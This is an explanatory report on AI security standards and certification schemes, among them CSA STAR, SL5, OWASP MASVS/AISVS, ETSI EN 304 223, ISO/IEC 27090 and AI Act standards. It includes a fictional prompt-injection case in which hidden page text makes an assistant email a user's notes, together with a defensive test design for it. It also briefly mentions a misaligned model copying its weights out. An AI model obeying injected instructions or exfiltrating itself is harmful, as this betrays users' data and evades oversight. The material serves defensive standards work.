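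In March 2026 CSA published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), which sets conditions for auditors who assess the AICM as part of an ISO audit. Its companion, *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026), contains a maturity model for scoring how well an organisation manages each control area. An auditor following these documents must examine the AICM controls themselves.

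By November 2026, suppliers had four routes to Level 2, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. A supplier can extend an audit under ISO/IEC 27001 (the standard for information security management), ISO/IEC 42001, or both, or it can extend a SOC 2 examination, in which an assessment firm reports on a service company's controls. Every route requires a questionnaire that has passed Valid-AI-ted. Catugal (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*, reported a launch of Level 2 in November 2026, a year after the first version. Two suppliers that advertise "Level 2" may therefore have gone through rather different checks, so a buyer should look at the date and the route.

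Under the 2025 rules, a supplier could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them with a plan and a target date for fixing them, so a buyer who only counts the yeses will miss those gaps. The rule probably makes the answers more honest, since a company with one unfinished item doesn't have to choose between "no" and a false "yes".

Few AI suppliers had reached Level 2 by early 2026. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two, in November 2025, and Andesite AI became the third in late January, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026). With only three companies at that level, a buyer would rarely have found every shortlisted supplier there, which is when a register is most useful. Some well-known companies are listed because they hold an ISO certificate, such as Anthropic, whose entry dates from 21 October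 2025 in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). The whole registry held more than 3,400 assessments in May, according to Security Boulevard, but that total includes cloud services, which CSA has listed for years.

Security Boulevard also complained that the companies selling security products for AI agents were conspicuously absent. These vendors sell the gateways and monitoring tools that the controls call for, so buyers have good reason to want them assessed against the same list.

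In July 2026 CSA also began to show AIUC-1 certification on registry entries. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* that the scheme combines an annual review of controls with quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent to see what it does. Repeated attacks give a buyer recent evidence of how the agent behaves, which a questionnaire can't provide. CSA contributed to the AIUC-1 standard, so its recognition of the scheme is not an independent endorsement.

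### How to take part in the drafting

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) writes its catalogues through working groups. The Security Controls Catalog Working Group is responsible for the AICM, and anyone can join, including people who only want to listen. According to CSA's page for the group, a volunteer can make a useful contribution in as little as about 15 minutes by reviewing a nearly finished document, or can help write a publication from start to finish.

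Before publishing a draft, CSA opens it to public peer review until a stated date. For example, it invited comments on *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025) until 10 July 2025, the day it announced the matrix itself. It asked reviewers whether the mappings were accurate, complete and practical. A reviewer who has run an ISO 42001 audit but knows little about machine learning could still show that the ISO standard already covers a control the draft marks as a gap.

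The process suits comments on wording and scope. A CIS reviewer can try a setting on a computer and report that it breaks something, whereas a reviewer of an AICM control has to argue about what an organisation should do and what an auditor could accept as evidence. CSA staff also play a large part in the work. Catteddu, the CSA's chief technology officer, helps lead the working group for the cloud matrix and wrote the introduction to the AICM.

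### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

In April 2026 CSA announced an extension of the AICM to much larger dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that CSA launched for AI security and safety, runs the project, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving pays for it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) criticises many existing controls as too abstract to validate or too static to capture what a system does while running. It set out four phases:

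- From June to September 2026, the project would turn risk scenarios into control language on matters such as limits to autonomy and containment, and decide what evidence an auditor needs.
- From October to December 2026, it would write the tests, for example of whether an agent keeps to its permitted tools when someone tries to jailbreak it.
- From January to June 2027, it would run pilot assessments with AI labs, cloud providers and other companies, and train assessors.
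- From July to December 2027, it would publish registry entries and a report on the state of these controls.

The project started roughly on time. According to the project page (Cloud Security Alliance, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*), a group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is working on the controls. Qualified experts can apply to join the group, and organisations can volunteer for a pilot audit. The April plan allowed four months for writing the controls, but the page schedules it across 2026 and 2027. The completion date is still December 2027. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) promoted the project again in August, it described three phases but included no controls, and none seem to have appeared since.

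The intended tests go well beyond a policy review. One would demonstrate that a kill switch works under pressure, which an auditor could watch. Another would verify that nobody can bypass human approval, which is much harder to establish because a test can show only that the attempts made during it failed. An annex recording who attacked the system, for how long and with what access would help readers judge how much confidence a pass justifies.

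### The SL5 Standard: a baseline for a few developers

CSA wrote the AICM for almost any organisation that makes, sells or uses AI, while the *SL5 Standard* is for the few developers whose models a government might try to steal. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The number refers to the strength of the attacker and is unrelated to STAR levels, which refer to how much checking a supplier has gone through.

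In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) define the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of published knowledge, with a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend it. They dated their preliminary draft March 2026 and posted it to a research archive in May. They mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more to a rival state than almost anything else it could steal.

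Members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wrote the draft. The task force's technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. A separate group of executives gives direction. The acknowledgements list Anthropic's deputy head of security, OpenAI's head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, among others, with a note that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in the document.

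The requirements are far stricter than those in a general baseline. The developer's main network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, the most valuable models are kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and signed software can run. A physical limit on the outgoing connection restricts how fast data can leave. If the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries at most one megabyte a second, a thief who had defeated every other defence would still need about 23 days to send them out, which gives the defenders time to notice.

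That limit also slows the developer's own work. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training one model across several sites might become infeasible, or might depend on people carrying encrypted drives between buildings, perhaps daily. No standards body could reasonably ask this of a hospital or a software company. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with the right security features, and leaves many other necessary controls for later versions.

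The draft standard is very demanding, but it still builds on an older catalogue. It is written as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the same method NIST chose for its own AI work. The overlay is meant to show organisations that already use the NIST catalogue only what is new. The section on buildings had to be kept outside the overlay because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent.

Many of the people who wrote the draft would also have to follow it. Laboratory engineers know which measures would stop research altogether, but their employers would pay for the measures and so have a reason to prefer cheaper ones. The published text doesn't look especially lenient, and it includes questions the drafters haven't settled. They don't know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data from outside, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker.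 They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against such an attacker, and ask whether governments would have to help, perhaps under new legal powers. They treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, but leave measures specific to it for a later version.

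## Testable requirements for apps and phones: OWASP

A tester can examine a phone app without help from the company that made it, because the app is usually available in a public store. The tester can download it, take it apart, run it on a phone and watch what it saves and sends. Attackers can do much the same, as NowSecure, which sells mobile app testing, points out in its *Industry News*. By contrast, an auditor who works from the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix needs the supplier to open its records, and no outsider could inspect a weight enclave at a frontier laboratory.

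OWASP's mobile requirements suit that tester. If a requirement comes with a test, the developer, a customer and a stranger can all run it and compare results, so nobody has to take the supplier's word. OWASP also publishes the text for free on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss shared files. A tester who finds an app that passes every test and still leaks data can propose the missing test there. People who find such gaps rarely sit on standards committees, so a body that took proposals only from paying members would miss most of their discoveries.

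Other organisations can also reuse a public text. Google's Android developer page *Log Info Disclosure* labels the risk with OWASP's storage category. NowSecure lists several schemes and publications that refer to OWASP's mobile documents, including the App Defense Alliance's app assessment programme and two NIST publications.

Volunteers maintain the documents, and OWASP says that donations do not influence the content. Anyone can propose a change, but the project leaders control the final text, according to OWASP's *Acknowledgments*.

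Limiting a standard to testable requirements leaves some risks unchecked, though. The app-protection company Guardsquare (2023) reported that when OWASP rewrote its mobile standard, it set out to remove checks that nobody could verify from outside, for instance with a scan. That probably matters little for a torch app. It matters more for an app with an AI assistant, because much of the work may happen on a model provider's servers. A tester can watch a prompt leave the phone but can't see how long the provider keeps it.

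### From a control to a test

OWASP divides its mobile guidance into three linked documents. The Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS) has 24 controls in eight groups: storage, cryptography, authentication, network communication, platform interaction, code quality, resilience against tampering, and privacy. The Mobile Application Security Weakness Enumeration (MASWE) lists the specific ways apps fail those controls. The Mobile Application Security Testing Guide (MASTG) contains the tests.

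The testing guide used to consist of long chapters that mixed background with several kinds of analysis. Holguera, who co-leads the mobile project and works for NowSecure, writes in *OWASP Releases MASTG v2.0* that contributors spent three years breaking it into more than 860 linked pieces, including tests, demonstrations and advice on repairs. For example, one old chapter on anti-debugging became two tests, one that searches the app's code and one that monitors the app while it runs. OWASP released version 2.0 in June 2026.

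The list of weaknesses had been in beta since mid-2024, and 89 of its 119 draft entries were still placeholders, according to NowSecure. For version 1.0.0, released on 17 August 2026, OWASP merged near-duplicates and cut the list to 78 entries. Every entry now describes the weakness, how it gets into an app, what harm it can do and how to fix it.

Control MASVS-STORAGE-2 shows how the documents fit together. Open Security Architecture's *OWASP Mobile Application Security Verification Standard v2.1* words it as "The app prevents leakage of sensitive data". An app can leak data in dozens of ways, so a developer who learns only that the app failed this control doesn't know what to fix. The weakness is more specific. In NowSecure's example, the app fails MASWE-0005 because it still writes too much to its log after release. Programmers use the log, a running record of what a program does, to trace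 faults, but apps sometimes write passwords into it by accident.

In OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0231*, an Android test first published in beta, the tester looks for the leak by running a code-searching tool such as semgrep, which lists every place where the app writes to a log. The app fails if any of those places logs sensitive information. For iPhones, OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0066* supplies sample code that deliberately logs a secret token, so testers can first check whether their tools catch a known leak.

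Holguera writes that the new tests require no interpretation, which is a little too strong for this one, because someone still has to decide whether a logged item is sensitive. A password obviously is. If the app logs users' chatbot questions, a question about back pain is probably sensitive too, but the search tool can't determine that. Still, the test would catch this AI-related leak even though it doesn't mention AI.

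Some weakness numbers have changed meaning since the beta list, in which MASWE-0005 meant access keys left inside the app's package and MASWE-0001 meant logging. A report from 2025 that cites MASWE-0005 therefore describes a different problem from a report that cites it today. OWASP has made the new numbers permanent, so their meanings should not change again.

OWASP does not certify apps or vendors, and it does not recognise anyone's claim to comply with MASVS. A buyer who sees such a claim should ask which tests the vendor ran, on which version of the app, and what the results were.

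### What the mobile documents cover of AI

In NowSecure's 2026 survey of 485 senior security leaders, 95% said their organisations put AI in their mobile apps. NowSecure has an interest in a high figure because it sells a solution to the concerns this raises, but app testers would routinely encounter AI even if the figure were much lower.

None of the 24 MASVS controls is specific to AI. The weakness titles in the beta list, shown in the site index on OWASP's *MASTG-APP-0027*, don't mention AI, models or prompts either. NowSecure's account of version 1.0.0 describes merging and rewriting but mentions no new entry on AI. So a tester mostly has to work out which general item applies.

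The OWASP items closest to covering a model file stored on the phone concern tampering and reverse engineering. One beta weakness is a failure to verify the integrity of an app's resources, and a model file is arguably a resource. If an attacker swaps the file for one that gives bad medical advice, an app that checks its resources should detect the change. Another entry covers resources that the developer hasn't obfuscated (scrambled to make them harder to study), which is relevant to copying. But OWASP puts these resilience checks in a separate testing profile, so a team that tests an app only for standard security may never run them. An entry on model files would settle whether they count as resources and which ones are worth protecting.

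General privacy rules cover data sent to a model provider more fully. The controls require an app to minimise its access to sensitive data and to be transparent about how it collects and uses data. An older test in the guide covers sensitive data that an app shares with third parties through embedded services. A model provider is a third party, so a tester can intercept the app's traffic, read the prompts and compare them with the privacy notice. The titles do not mention cleaning up a prompt before it leaves the phone or how the provider uses it afterwards. Google's advice is more specific: Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* prioritises removing sensitive data before it reaches the model, and also recommends limiting what the model can access and filtering its answers.

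The guide comes closest to AI in its material on phone assistants. Apple's App Intents framework lets developers declare actions that their apps can perform, such as sending a message or booking a table. According to NowSecure, Siri in iOS 27 can discover these actions, invoke them and combine them across several apps. OWASP's guide has an entry titled "App Intents and AI Agent Exposure" and another on Siri's older shortcuts. Both are in the "Knowledge" section, which gives testers background. A verdict requires a test with a stated fail condition and a linked weakness, and no title in the beta list refers to assistants or agents.

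The largest gap is prompt injection. It fits best under OWASP's *MASVS-CODE-4*, "The app validates and sanitizes all untrusted inputs," but the control's explanation gives only SQL injection and two other classical attacks as examples. Because prompt injection has no complete fix like the one for SQL injection, a developer could follow CODE-4 as fully as anyone knows how and still ship an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions.

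Apple's and Google's advice on prompt injection is ahead of the list that testers use. NowSecure reported that Apple gave a session on the security of agentic features at its June 2026 developer conference, which covered instructions hidden in calendar events, social feeds and web results. Google has a page on prompt injection for Android developers.

### An illustrative contribution

An outsider could help close that gap. The app and draft wording in the following example are fictional, but the steps come from OWASP's instructions.

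Suppose a reading app saves web pages and has an assistant that can summarise them and email the user's saved pages and notes. A tester saves a page containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the user's notes to a stranger's address. The assistant sends them. The tester reports this privately to the app's developer, then turns to OWASP because other apps probably have the same fault.

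OWASP's *How Can You Contribute?* recommends opening a discussion before writing anything, since the project may reject finished work that doesn't qualify. Someone would probably object that MASWE already covers untrusted data. In version 1.0.0, OWASP merged nine separate entries on unsafe handling of data into one, and it may not want to split that entry again. The tester could reply that the remedy is different because developers can't remove the instructions from a web page and have to limit what the assistant may do after reading it. If OWASP agreed with the objection, the tester could still write a new test under the existing weakness, which would be less work and nearly as useful.

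Suppose the project accepts the argument. The tester opens an issue, much like a CIS ticket, and drafts a weakness entry in the four parts that version 1.0.0 uses:

- **What it is:** The app puts text from an untrusted source into the input of a model that can trigger actions in the app.
- **How it gets in:** Developers let an assistant read web pages, messages or shared files while it has access to those actions.
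- **Impact:** An attacker can read the user's private data or act in the user's name.
- **How to fix it:** Withhold sensitive actions while the model's input contains untrusted text, or make the app ask the user to confirm each action.

According to OWASP's *Writing MAS Weaknesses & Tests*, which predates the 2026 releases, an entry should avoid terms specific to Android or iOS where possible and must link to at least one MASVS control. For that control, the tester chooses CODE-4. Platform-specific advice goes in a separate file that links to the phone maker's documentation. For Android, the tester could link to Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, which distinguishes injection by the user from injection through outside material such as websites and files.

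The test is harder to write. The obvious method is to load the hostile page and see whether the assistant obeys, but the model might obey on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, and two testers would then report different results for the same app. It would be better to assume that the attacker has already fooled the model. With Frida, a tool for watching and altering an app as it runs, the tester can replace the model's reply with a request to email the notes, and then see what the app does. The draft for Android might read:

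- **Steps:** Open an untrusted page in the assistant. Replace the model's reply with a request for a sensitive action. Record what the app does.
- **Observation:** The output should contain every action the app performed and any confirmation it showed first.
- **Evaluation:** The test case fails if the app performs a sensitive action without the user's confirmation.

This version gives the same result every time because it tests the ordinary code around the model. It doesn't measure how easily a stranger can fool the model, and it wouldn't catch a false summary. A user may also tap "yes" without reading. But if the app passes, a fooled assistant can't silently send anyone's notes to a stranger, which was the harm the tester found.

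OWASP also requires a working demonstration. The tester takes OWASP's small test app and changes one file so that the app contains the weakness. The demo can't rely on outside resources, so it can't call a provider's model over the internet. Instead, a few lines of code can stand in for the model and always return the harmful request. The file contains one function that sends an email immediately, marked FAIL in a comment, and another that asks the user first, marked PASS. A script runs the test and saves the output, so reviewers can check that the test flags exactly the code marked FAIL.

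The tester submits everything as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it enters the shared text. A reviewer might notice that the confirmation box shows only "Send email?" without the recipient, so a user could approve the attack unknowingly. The tester adds the recipient's address to the box, updates the evaluation to require it, and runs the demo again. If the reviewers approve, the project merges the change and includes it in the next numbered releases of MASWE and MASTG. Testers elsewhere can then fail other apps under the same weakness number.

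This is a lot of work for one volunteer. OWASP asks companies that want its highest contributor status to contribute one such set of weakness, tests and demos a month, along with two or three thorough reviews. A newcomer with less time can stop after opening the issue and hope somebody else writes the rest. The hidden-text page and a clear description of what happened would be valuable on their own.

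### A verification standard for AI systems

OWASP also addresses this problem with its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which covers AI systems wherever they run. Jim Manico founded the project and modelled it on OWASP's older standard for web applications. Its 12 chapters cover topics from training data and input validation, through access control and agents, to monitoring.

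The *Preface* to a draft of AISVS limits the requirements to AI-specific risks in the data, model, pipeline, agent or inference, and leaves general application security to other standards. OWASP also excludes governance, risk assessment methods and product recommendations. The reading app's developer would therefore need AISVS for the assistant and MASVS for the phone's storage, permissions and network connections.

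The draft *Preface* also excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance". Each requirement must be verifiable by testing, inspection or audit. This allows a wider range of requirements than OWASP's standard for mobile apps, because an inspector may read records that an outsider testing an app on a phone could not see. AISVS can therefore include a whole chapter on the integrity and traceability of training data. But it loses some of the independence that makes the mobile tests attractive, because a developer can prevent a check by refusing to show the records.

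Organisations choose among the three levels according to risk. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production, and intends it for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. An assistant with access to private notes would belong at Level 2.

A tester who finds a requirement too brief can turn to the project's research wiki. For each requirement, it gives the attacks that the requirement addresses, ways to verify it, and known gaps such as immature tools or open research questions. The record of gaps is particularly useful, because a requirement can be perfectly clear while the tools for checking it are still poor. The wiki does not yet amount to an equivalent of the mobile testing guide, with hundreds of linked tests and working demonstrations. OWASP has a separate AI Testing Guide, but OWASP still classes it as an incubator project. (The OWASP AI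 Exchange is a different effort again, with close links to the formal standards bodies.)

People can propose changes to AISVS by opening an issue on GitHub, and the project may then ask them for a pull request. Once OWASP publishes a version, it locks that version's folder and makes later changes in a new one. Work on version 1.01 has begun. Requirement numbers can change between versions, so OWASP advises writers to include the version, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". A contract that cites only "C9.4.3" could refer to a different requirement after an update, much as happened with the mobile weakness numbers.

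### Ranked lists of risks

OWASP's best-known AI documents are its Top 10 lists, which rank risks and explain how to reduce them. A different OWASP group, the GenAI Security Project, writes one list for applications built on large language models and another for agentic applications. It published the agentic list in December 2025 with input from more than 100 experts, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025).

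The project changed how it ranks risks for the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, announced in September. It weighed the judgement of hundreds of experts against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the first edition to do this with a large body of incident data. He added that expert judgement and the incident data matched most clearly on "Excessive Agency", now third on the list. An application has this problem when its model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than the job needs, like the reading assistant that could email private notes while summarising a stranger's page.

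Incident data is an improvement on a poll of experts, who may overrate attacks they've seen recently, but it is biased toward failures that people notice. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, somebody notices and may report it, but the owner of a fraud-detection model may never find out that poisoned training data has made it slightly worse at detecting fraud. Excessive Agency probably deserves its high place, but a risk with few recorded incidents isn't necessarily rare.

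A ranked list of risks can't replace a verification standard, because a tester can't mark "Excessive Agency" as met or not met. How much agency is excessive depends on the app's job. A mail assistant needs permission to send email, but a summariser doesn't. A tester needs a definite condition, such as the fictional test's requirement that the app must not send notes without confirmation. The list also always has ten places, so a risk can drop off because others have grown, even if it is as serious as before. A vendor's promise to "cover the OWASP Top 10" is therefore much vaguer than a promise to meet named AISVS requirements.

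The standard is less helpful to a team with only one free week, because it doesn't rank the requirements within each level by how often attackers succeed. The Top 10 gives that team somewhere to start. It also reaches developers who will never read a verification standard, because Google bases parts of Android Developers' *Mitigate AI risks in your app* on OWASP's descriptions of the risks.

Outsiders can also help write the lists. The GenAI project develops each publication in stages, typically four, and volunteers can join at any stage through its Slack channels, according to OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor*. Someone who has seen several agents fail can contribute without writing tests or code, although the result will be an argument about priorities rather than a testable requirement.

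In September 2026 the same project announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. It intends the standard to extend the existing guidance to controls enforced while an agent runs. For the reading app, such a control could block the email when the assistant tried to send it, even if no tester had examined the app.

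## Formal standards with legal effect: ETSI, ISO and the European bodies

No regulator has to give OWASP's text any weight, so a company can meet every OWASP requirement and still not know whether it has obeyed the law. This uncertainty is acceptable for voluntary guidance, but less satisfactory once a government can fine a company or take its product off the market.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Neither providers nor regulators can tell from this requirement how much testing is enough. Legislators leave such details to standards bodies because they would otherwise have to amend the law whenever attacks changed, so the procedures of those bodies are very important.

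Formal bodies have a defined membership, usually one national organisation per country, and the members vote under published rules. Before a European vote, the national organisations run public consultations, which a presentation published by the Council of the EU describes as open to all interested parties. This gives small firms a known place to make their case, even if they lose. Some of the resulting standards also gain legal effect, which no CIS benchmark or OWASP list can acquire by itself.

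### From a British code to a European Standard

In January 2025 the British government published its voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI published a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, in April, and a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. Its definition of end-users still refers to the British code, mentioning expectations that "the voluntary Code" places on developers.

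Companies, public authorities and research institutes can join ETSI directly and send experts to its technical committees. A committee can approve a technical specification on its own, but a European Standard also needs a vote by national standards organisations. ETSI opened that procedure for EN 304 223 on 8 September 2025 and adopted the standard on 8 December. During those three months, the national organisations consulted the public in their countries. Lithuania, for instance, took comments from 25 September to 24 November.

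National organisations then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Slovenia published its version on 6 January, according to its listing of the ETSI text.

The vote seems to have changed the content very little. ETSI counted 72 trackable items in the April specification, and the December standard also has 72 numbered provisions. Lithuania's page for the ETSI draft shows no comments, though one small country is weak evidence. A public enquiry improves a text only if people who understand AI security hear about it in time.

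The 13 principles follow an AI system through its life:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as function and performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
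| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities. |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

Provision 5.2.1-3.1, under principle 5, states that "System Operators should ensure that a known good state can be restored." A system operator is an organisation that deploys or maintains an AI system. If an attacker planted false notes in an agent's memory, the operator would need a copy of the memory from before the attack and a way to tell which copies are clean. The preceding provision says operators "shall" adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but the ability to restore a good state is only recommended, so an operator with such a plan and no usable backup still conforms.

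Of the 72 provisions, 23 contain only recommendations. Operators "shall" log what the system and its users do but only "should" analyse the logs, so a firm can conform without analysing them. Using independent security testers is also a recommendation. ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformity, and a guide, TR 104 128, with examples of how to implement the provisions.

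National bodies had to adopt the ETSI standard, but companies don't have to follow it. Estonia's entry for the standard lists no related directive or regulation. The standard may still spread through supply chains, because under provision 5.1.2-7 an organisation that works with an external provider should ensure that the provider follows it too.

### How ISO/IEC 27090 reached publication

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for information technology through a joint committee. Experts draft the standards, but only national bodies, such as DIN for Germany and BSI for Britain, vote on them. A company that wants to influence a standard therefore has to join its national body's committee and persuade its members first.

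ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats specific to AI systems, and its stages were typical:

- **Working drafts:** A working group began the text in 2022.
- **Committee draft:** National bodies on the committee had until 21 March 2024 to vote and comment, according to the ISO/IEC record.
- **Draft International Standard:** This version came out in April 2025 for a wider vote, which normally takes 12 weeks. The German public could comment on the ISO/IEC draft until 9 July. To pass, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative.
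- **Final draft:** The text reached this stage on 12 March 2026. The last vote is normally eight weeks long and leaves room only for editorial corrections.
- **Publication:** The standard appeared on 14 October 2026, as the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC (2026) records.

The votes took only a few months of those four years. The committee spent most of the time drafting and dealing with comments, including a year between the committee draft and the next version. Language models gained tools, memory and access to email while the committee worked, though the final text does cover prompt injection.

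The resulting guidance aims to help organisations understand attacks, detect them and reduce the harm. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a specialist's commentary, it covers at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page on the attack, its consequences and the remedies. The commentary criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents, bugs and insiders. The criticism about insiders seems fair, because an employee who copies a model's weights onto a memory stick is a serious threat to many AI companies. Older security standards give advice on insiders, but readers have to know to look there.

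### The AI Act and its late standards

To give a European Standard legal effect, the European Commission first asks the standards bodies for a standard to support a particular law. After the bodies draft and approve it, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a product that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

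Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. With a harmonised standard for cybersecurity, the firm could show the regulator that it had met each clause, and the regulator would need a reason to doubt that this was enough. If there were no such standard, the firm would have to argue that the defences and tests it chose were adequate. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a firm could still make that argument when one exists, but few firms would want to.

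The firm can't yet take the easier route for cybersecurity. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The delay helped change the law. In 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The amended Act instead sets fixed dates. Rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Council had given its final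 approval by the end of June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

EN 18286 is the only standard so far to have completed the whole process for the AI Act. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures that a provider of AI systems must have. Countries had 12 weeks from 30 October 2025 to vote and comment on the draft, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The standard was formally approved in June 2026 and published by the end of July. On 19 October the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported.

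The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further behind ("pr" marks a draft). Its enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, according to the public record for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, but the earlier delays give little reason to expect that date to hold. EN 18286 took roughly three months after publication to reach the Official Journal. If prEN 18282 is published on time and takes as long, the recruitment firm will have its presumption of conformity from about April 2027, less than eight months before the rules apply.

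The draft is more technical than EN 304 223. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to fool a model, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. A later chapter requires testing and covers acceptance criteria, and an annex links the clauses to the Act. But the section on threats to generative AI, including language models, is only about a page long. Like OWASP's AISVS, the draft leaves conventional security to other standards.

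If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets a provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible while the tools are immature, but two systems could both conform with quite different levels of protection, so an authority would have to read the justifications.

Voting members of CEN and CENELEC come from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Britain is one of those seven, so it can vote on a standard that supports an EU law that doesn't bind it.

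Time pressure has weakened the procedure. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a draft could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from such an enquiry would wait for the next version. If a reviewer pointed out that a page on generative AI was too little, and the national bodies approved the draft anyway, the version with legal effect could keep the fault even if everybody agreed with the reviewer. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

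Outsiders also struggle to see who drafts the standards, because ongoing projects are confidential (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025). In May 2025, according to the European Ombudsman, a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of one working group. The dispute led to an inquiry, and the Commission was asked to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Anyone can look up which countries vote, but the experts' employers may have more influence on the wording.

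No harmonised standard is being prepared for developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. These developers can instead follow a code of practice, but doing so doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### How open text enters the committees

People who don't sit on a standards committee can take part in this process through the OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide to attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The *AI Exchange* gives its length as 383 pages. Anyone can raise a question on GitHub or apply to join the authors on Slack. OWASP credits 83 people from 25 countries.

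Rob van der Veer of the Software Improvement Group, a software consultancy, founded and leads the project. He is OWASP's official liaison to CEN and CENELEC and co-editor in the working group responsible for prEN 18282. OWASP contributes the Exchange's text without copyright or attribution requirements, so the drafters can cut it, reword it and combine it with other material. The committee then debates it like any other proposal, and the national bodies vote on the result.

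OWASP applied for liaison status in January 2024, and the European countries approved the request after six weeks, according to *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (van der Veer, 2024). For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP can read the group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings, but it has no national vote. Before the approval, OWASP's participation depended on van der Veer's personal seat as a representative of the Netherlands, and some participants didn't take OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards organisation. The new status also lets him bring colleagues or send a substitute.

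*OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025), a message to OWASP's board, reports that the project successfully contributed its framework to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Act standard. Outsiders can't easily check how much of it remains in the standards, because the contributors gave up attribution and the drafts were confidential. EN 304 223 provides better public evidence, since it refers readers to the Exchange under ten of its 13 principles, although nobody has to follow those references to conform.

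A tester who understands an attack could therefore write a paragraph about it and later see the idea in a standard with legal effect, without spending years in meetings. The committees also benefit because, according to van der Veer, CEN and CENELEC needed outside experts for the difficult subject of AI security.

The contributor gives up credit in the standard and can't follow the argument over its wording. Readers also lose free access. Germany's standards body listed the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 from €233.60. A mistake that the Exchange could correct within days stays in a published standard until the next edition. One person is founder, liaison and co-editor, and so shapes both the proposal and the text of the standard. That probably makes the work faster and more coherent, but it leaves fewer independent people to notice a mistake.

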